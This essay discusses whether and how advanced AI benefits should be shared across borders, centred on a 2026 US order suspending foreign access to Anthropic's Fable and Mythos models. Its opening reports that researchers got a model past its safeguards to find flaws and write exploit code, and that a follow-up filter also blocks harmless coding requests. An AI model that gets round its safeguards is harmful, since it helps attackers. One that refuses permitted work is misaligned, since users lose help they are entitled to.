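The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that such a narrow trick is no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. The company later found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order denied foreigners few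 capabilities they couldn't get from other models. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence to compare with the company's account.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reports differ by a day on when the suspension ended, probably because the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the European Union's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access to Mythos, although Anthropic had invited it to use the model.

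Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Foreign users got back a slightly less useful model over which the US government had gained influence. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address foreign access specifically.

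Canada had gained access to Mythos earlier in June (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing wrong if they failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission said that such controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). At a G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist" (WOKV, 2026, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate*).

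Neither Americans nor foreigners had access to Fable during the suspension, but this equality didn't reassure Carney or Macron. They worried that a government their citizens can't vote for could switch off a service their countries had begun to rely on, and this concerned them more than Americans having greater access.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for their view that everyone, including people in other countries, is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They don't think any one argument supports the whole claim, but each covers cases that others miss.

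The first argument is that people have human rights to basics such as food, health care and education, so they have a claim to any technology that is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure them. A district with one doctor for 50,000 people might get its first reliable diagnoses from an AI model. States have the main duty to help their own residents, but when they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, including foreign governments and companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most people don't yet need AI to secure their rights. The argument stops applying once basic needs are met.

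The argument from beneficence is that if developers can do an enormous amount of good at little sacrifice to themselves, they ought to do it, whether the recipients are starving or merely less well off. One objection is that advanced models cost a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this cost is small compared with the benefit to the whole world. But the argument requires the cost to be small for the developers. Losing a leg wouldn't be a small sacrifice, even if it saved a thousand other people's legs. The argument is much stronger once a model exists, because letting more people benefit from a non-rival good may cost the developers little.

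Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those with better luck may have a duty to narrow the gap, and sharing technology is one way to do so. Critics can accept that the gap is unfair but deny that anyone has a duty to close it, or ask why rich countries shouldn't simply send money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries aren't sending enough. The argument may also support more than they claim, because if Arvel kept nine-tenths of the benefits of AI and gave Brune the rest, a child born in Brune would still be worse off through no fault of their own.

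Another argument is that fairness requires giving something back to the people who contributed to AI. Developers draw on centuries of science and on miners, teachers, taxpayers and people whose writing became training data. Robert Nozick objected that people owe nothing for benefits they merely happen to receive, but AI companies actively use these contributions to make money. It is less clear that everyone has contributed. A fisherman on a remote island may have done nothing that helped to build a model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that because nobody can trace all the contributions, the best practical policy is to let everyone benefit. That is sensible, but it gives the fisherman a share because contributions are hard to trace, not because he is owed one.

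The last argument is that those who gain from an unjust world economy, including AI companies, which gain from global supply chains, should help to correct it. Governments and international bodies enforce rules on trade, investment and property that shape people's lives whether or not they agreed to them. Some of these rules protect industries in rich countries or let corrupt rulers sell a country's oil and keep the money. The argument assumes that principles of justice apply between countries, and it would no longer hold if the world economy became just.

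### A share for everyone, but how large?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only the idea that some people may keep all the benefits. They say everyone can be owed something significant while some are owed more. Suppose a model is worth 100 points to the state of Arvel, which can pass on benefits worth 0, 1, 20 or 80 points to the state of Brune. Their claim rules out 0 and presumably 1, but leaves open whether 20 is enough. That depends on how badly off people in Brune are, what they contributed, whether Arvel has treated them unjustly and what other countries are doing to help.

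The benefits can also take any form, including ordinary sales if the price doesn't keep many people out. So the claim doesn't entitle anyone in Brune to equal access to the model, or to any access if the benefits come another way.

For the same reason, it provides little basis for condemning the order of 12 June. Foreigners could still use Anthropic's older models, and nineteen days is a short time to wait for a slightly better one. But they lost the assurance that the benefits would continue. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list protection from domination as a possible further argument for wide access but don't develop it. It seems closer to Carney's complaint than any of their five arguments.

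### Does justice stop at the border?

Rawls applied his rule about benefiting the worst off only within individual societies. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that well-ordered societies must help poorer ones only until those can maintain just or decent institutions. He imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second.

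If Arvel spent twenty years building data centres while Brune chose longer holidays, Brune's claim to an equal share of AI looks weak. It would be stronger if Brune had tried to buy chips and Arvel had blocked the sale. Even if Arvel blocked nothing, Brune could point out that its children didn't choose the longer holidays. Rawls would say a people is responsible for its decisions across generations, much as a family is, but we don't usually think a child should have worse medical care because her grandparents saved too little.

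Thomas Nagel gave a different reason for thinking that borders matter in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to make those laws in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities that result. It doesn't stand in this relation to foreigners, who have claims to basic rights and to help in emergencies, but not to equality. Nagel could therefore agree that a malaria patient in Brune has a claim to a medicine that Arvel's model designed, but deny that a start-up in Brune has a claim to the same model as its competitors in Arvel.

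But states with advanced AI do coerce people abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that if a data centre begins serving such companies later, its owner or operator must get a licence. American officials, whom nobody in Malaysia elects, can thus decide which customers a data centre in Malaysia may serve.

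Nagel could reply that the US doesn't claim to act in the name of Malaysians, so it owes them no equality. But then a conqueror could escape demands for equality by admitting that he rules only for his own benefit. A better reply is that a state can stop coercing foreigners without giving them an equal share of anything. If Arvel stops interfering with Brune's purchases, it has dealt with the complaint about coercion.

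So the views of Rawls and Nagel may allow Arvel to share very little, but they don't obviously allow it to hold Brune back. Arvel needs a different kind of reason to justify that.

### Inventors and national security

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that inventing a model gives its builders a right to *all* of its benefits. They agree that effort and investment can earn a larger return, and they note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' material interests. But owning a model means that everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and an inventor has to explain how his work alone could impose that duty on people who never agreed to it, especially if those people helped produce the model.

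In June, however, the inventor wanted to sell its model abroad and the government stopped it. To defend such a ban, a state has to appeal to its duty to protect its own people rather than to the inventor's rights.

Governments may plausibly give some priority to their own citizens. Suppose a state, Arvel, has an advanced AI model, and letting another state, Brune, use it would save 1,000 lives a year in Brune but cause five deaths a year in Arvel. Even if Arvel's government gives its own citizens' lives ten times the weight, the five deaths count as 50, and the 1,000 lives outweigh them. If access would cause 200 deaths a year in Arvel, they would count as 2,000, and the government could reasonably refuse, but only if there were no safer way to save the 1,000, such as sending Brune medicines made with the model.

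"National security" can also refer to several aims. Keeping a model from criminals protects people in every country. Keeping it from a rival's army protects people in Arvel and perhaps its allies. Withholding it to win trade concessions from Brune gives Arvel power rather than protection, so Arvel can't justify that to people in Brune as a safety measure.

Lutnick's order was a blunt way to pursue either of the first two aims. It barred a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal, although both could presumably have learned Amazon's technique. A temporary order can be broad while officials investigate, as when regulators ground every aircraft of one type after a crash. But they do so because of a fault in the aircraft, regardless of who is flying it. S&P Global (2026) reports that other government agencies didn't review the order beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of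 export controls, told Congress that no review was required.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Foreign users would also need some way to be heard, perhaps through their own governments, because they can't vote out officials who make a mistake.

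### Four ways to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides sharing into three kinds: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Building a country's own skills and infrastructure deserves separate treatment, because all three kinds of sharing may do little good without them.

| What Arvel shares | What Brune gains | Who keeps control | What danger could spread |
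|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in Brune | It can train and run its own models | Mostly Brune, though Arvel can stop future deliveries | Brune or its customers could train a dangerous model |
| A hosted model | Immediate use | The company, and Arvel's government | Misuse, which the company can detect and stop |
| Model weights | Use that nobody can withdraw | Brune | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards |
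| Money | Whatever it needs most | Brune, once it has the money | Little directly |
| Training, internet connections and testing staff | The ability to use and check AI | Brune | Little, though attackers can use some of the same skills |

The options that give Brune the most independence in AI are also among the most dangerous. GovAI's report identifies this as one of the main difficulties with sharing, along with competing interests and the risk that powerful states will use sharing to pressure others.

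Chips have become harder to share because people can use them remotely. The November rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power, which is equivalent to about 760 of the H100 chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because US officials think buyers there might pass them on. Dechert warns that licensing problems could delay projects and reduce the value of the collateral behind loans. Countries may therefore pay more for data centres even if they eventually get every licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the same rule formally ended a Biden-era system of chip export controls that the government had already stopped enforcing.

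Access to hosted models is quicker to provide, and companies already sell it in most countries. GovAI's report acknowledges that special efforts to share AI might be redundant if the market spreads it fast enough. The market seems more likely to do so for ordinary chatbots than for the strongest models. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few approved customers after a request from the US government, Axios reported. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that it is also legally unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Until courts or legislators settle this, a country that relies on hosted models can't easily predict when a foreign government may cut it off.

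Giving money avoids most of these dangers, but somebody has to decide who gets it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a proposal for a "Windfall Trust", which would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI on behalf of everyone alive. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and paid in 1%, the trust would have $10 billion. That is about $1.20 each if divided equally among 8.3 billion people, or about $14 each if divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Someone who thinks that each person owns an equal share of humanity's knowledge might prefer equal division. A prioritarian would prefer giving the money to the poorest, since $14 matters much more to a person living on less than $3 a day than $1.20 does to someone well off.

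GovAI's report suggests that governments could start immediately with low-risk measures, such as funding basic digital infrastructure and AI tools that serve development goals. This is good advice, though a country that received only this help would still depend on others for its strongest models.

Most official proposals have been of the safer kind. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund for AI, and the UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which GovAI's report suggests could host negotiations about sharing. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, partly to help poorer countries develop AI. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s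 latest models scorches its hopes*).

Both governments have since moved to control technology exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese draft of October 2026 that would add 40 technologies, many related to AI, to a list of controlled exports, banning 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately. The draft left it unclear what counts as exporting a model, which matters because Chinese developers have won users around the world by publishing their models' weights. Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a note from a French advisory council, had observed in June that the American approach closely resembled China's, in which the state asserts control.

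### The nuclear bargain

States have tried before to exchange unequal rights for shared benefits. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material.

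In return, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others develop it promise to do so. All members, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. GovAI's report describes a similar exchange in which countries get access to AI's benefits if they follow safety rules.

Indian critics called the nuclear system "apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used the word in the title of a 1998 essay defending India's recent nuclear tests. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Singh asked why deterrence should be good enough for the five nuclear states the treaty recognized but not for India. The treaty's cut-off date has no moral significance in itself. China qualified because it tested a bomb in 1964, while India first tested one in 1974, too late to qualify. A deontic egalitarian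 will find little that entitled the five to their status except that they tested bombs earlier.

One reply is that black South Africans never agreed to apartheid, whereas almost every state has joined the treaty and can leave on three months' notice. This is a real difference, but joining doesn't make the terms fair. Some governments joined under pressure from stronger ones, and a poor country may accept a bad bargain because the alternative is worse.

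More importantly, states without nuclear weapons gain from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each gives up the option of building a bomb, but so do its neighbours. South Africa built six bombs under apartheid, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Giving every state a bomb would also treat them equally, but it would be much more dangerous, unless Kenneth Waltz was right that deterrence makes war less likely as nuclear weapons spread.

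Defenders can add that the inequality was meant to be temporary. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. But the five have never set a date for giving up the rest, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the others can no longer threaten to let it expire. The promise of disarmament helped make the bargain acceptable, and it becomes less convincing with every decade. Most states were probably right to sign, but they still have a good complaint against the five.

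### Where the comparison fails

A similar treaty for AI would be much harder to verify. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Someone can copy model weights onto a few drives and leave the originals in place. Large collections of chips are easier to find, but counting them doesn't reveal what they are running.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a typical bomb needs about 90%, so a country has to do a lot of extra work to turn fuel into bomb material. Fable differs from Mythos mainly in its safeguards, which a state with the weights could remove with fairly little work.

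Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind in medicine and industry as well as in war. To be worth signing, an AI treaty would therefore have to offer such countries much larger peaceful benefits than the nuclear treaty does. It also couldn't use a fixed date to decide which states count as having advanced AI. Other companies may soon match Mythos, so a list of states with such models might be out of date before most parliaments had ratified the treaty.

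Disarmament has no exact equivalent in AI either. Arvel could dismantle a warhead without hurting anyone, but deleting a model that its hospitals use every day could harm patients. It could more reasonably promise to put its most dangerous systems under joint control, or to stop developing a few capabilities, such as pathogen design. Companies rather than governments hold most of the best models, so Arvel would need laws requiring those companies to keep its promise.

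Brune's side of the deal would also be harder to reverse than Arvel's. If Brune closed its AI laboratories in exchange for access to Arvel's model, its engineers would soon find other jobs, and restarting the work might take years. Arvel could stop the service in an afternoon. One solution is for a third country to keep a copy of the weights and release it to Brune if Arvel withdraws the service without an agreed reason. That would make Arvel's promise more credible, but the extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

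The nuclear treaty is unequal, but it gives states without nuclear weapons written promises in return for their restraint. Those states received no such promises in return for the order of 12 June or the chip rule of 19 November.

### What can middle powers do?

Countries such as Canada, France, India and Brazil have money, engineers or markets that others want, but they don't make the most advanced models. They can buy from several suppliers, keep copies of open models, build their own or negotiate for secure access.

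Buying from several suppliers helps only if the same event won't stop them all. A Canadian hospital that used both Anthropic and OpenAI would be safe from a fault at either company, but one order from the US government could cut it off from both. A supplier in another country would protect it better, but if that country is China, the hospital also takes on the risk that the Chinese government will restrict exports.

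An open model is a cheaper form of insurance. Suppose the best foreign model is worth 10 points a year to Brune, an open model that it can run itself is worth 7, and there is a 5% chance each year that Arvel will cut off access for the whole year. Brune's expected loss is 0.5 points a year without a backup and 0.15 with the open model ready, so the backup is worth having if it costs less than 0.35 points a year. It also weakens Arvel's threats, because Brune would lose 3 points in a year's cut-off instead of 10. The open model may be a poor substitute for some purposes, particularly for finding software flaws before attackers do.

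Building an equally good model would remove the remaining loss of 0.15 points. If that cost Brune 2 points a year, it wouldn't be worth doing as insurance alone. If ten countries shared the cost, each would pay 0.2 points, and the extra bargaining power might well justify the 0.05-point difference. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation fails, and Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries to build AI under national control. Many of these countries are presumably paying for similar work. According to WOKV, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable.

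No country can become fully independent in this way. A report by Kerry and colleagues concludes that even the United States and China depend on others for some of what they need. A middle power should therefore first secure the services it couldn't do without for a month, such as hospital systems and the defence of its power grid. Trying to replace every foreign product would use up money it needs for those services.

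A state without advanced AI can also use what others need from it to negotiate better terms. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed providing advanced models through "trusted partners". A good agreement would require notice and reasons before a government cut off access, keep essential services running during a dispute and provide for an independent review. Without such terms, the US government could end a partner's access whenever it stopped trusting that partner.

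An agreement among rich democracies would leave out most of the world. Kenya was a guest at the summit where Macron asked the US to share, and if France wins secure access, people in Kenya can ask France for much the same thing. France might have good security reasons not to pass on a model like Mythos. It could still pass on software fixes and medicines, and help pay for the computers and trained staff that Kenyan hospitals need to use them.
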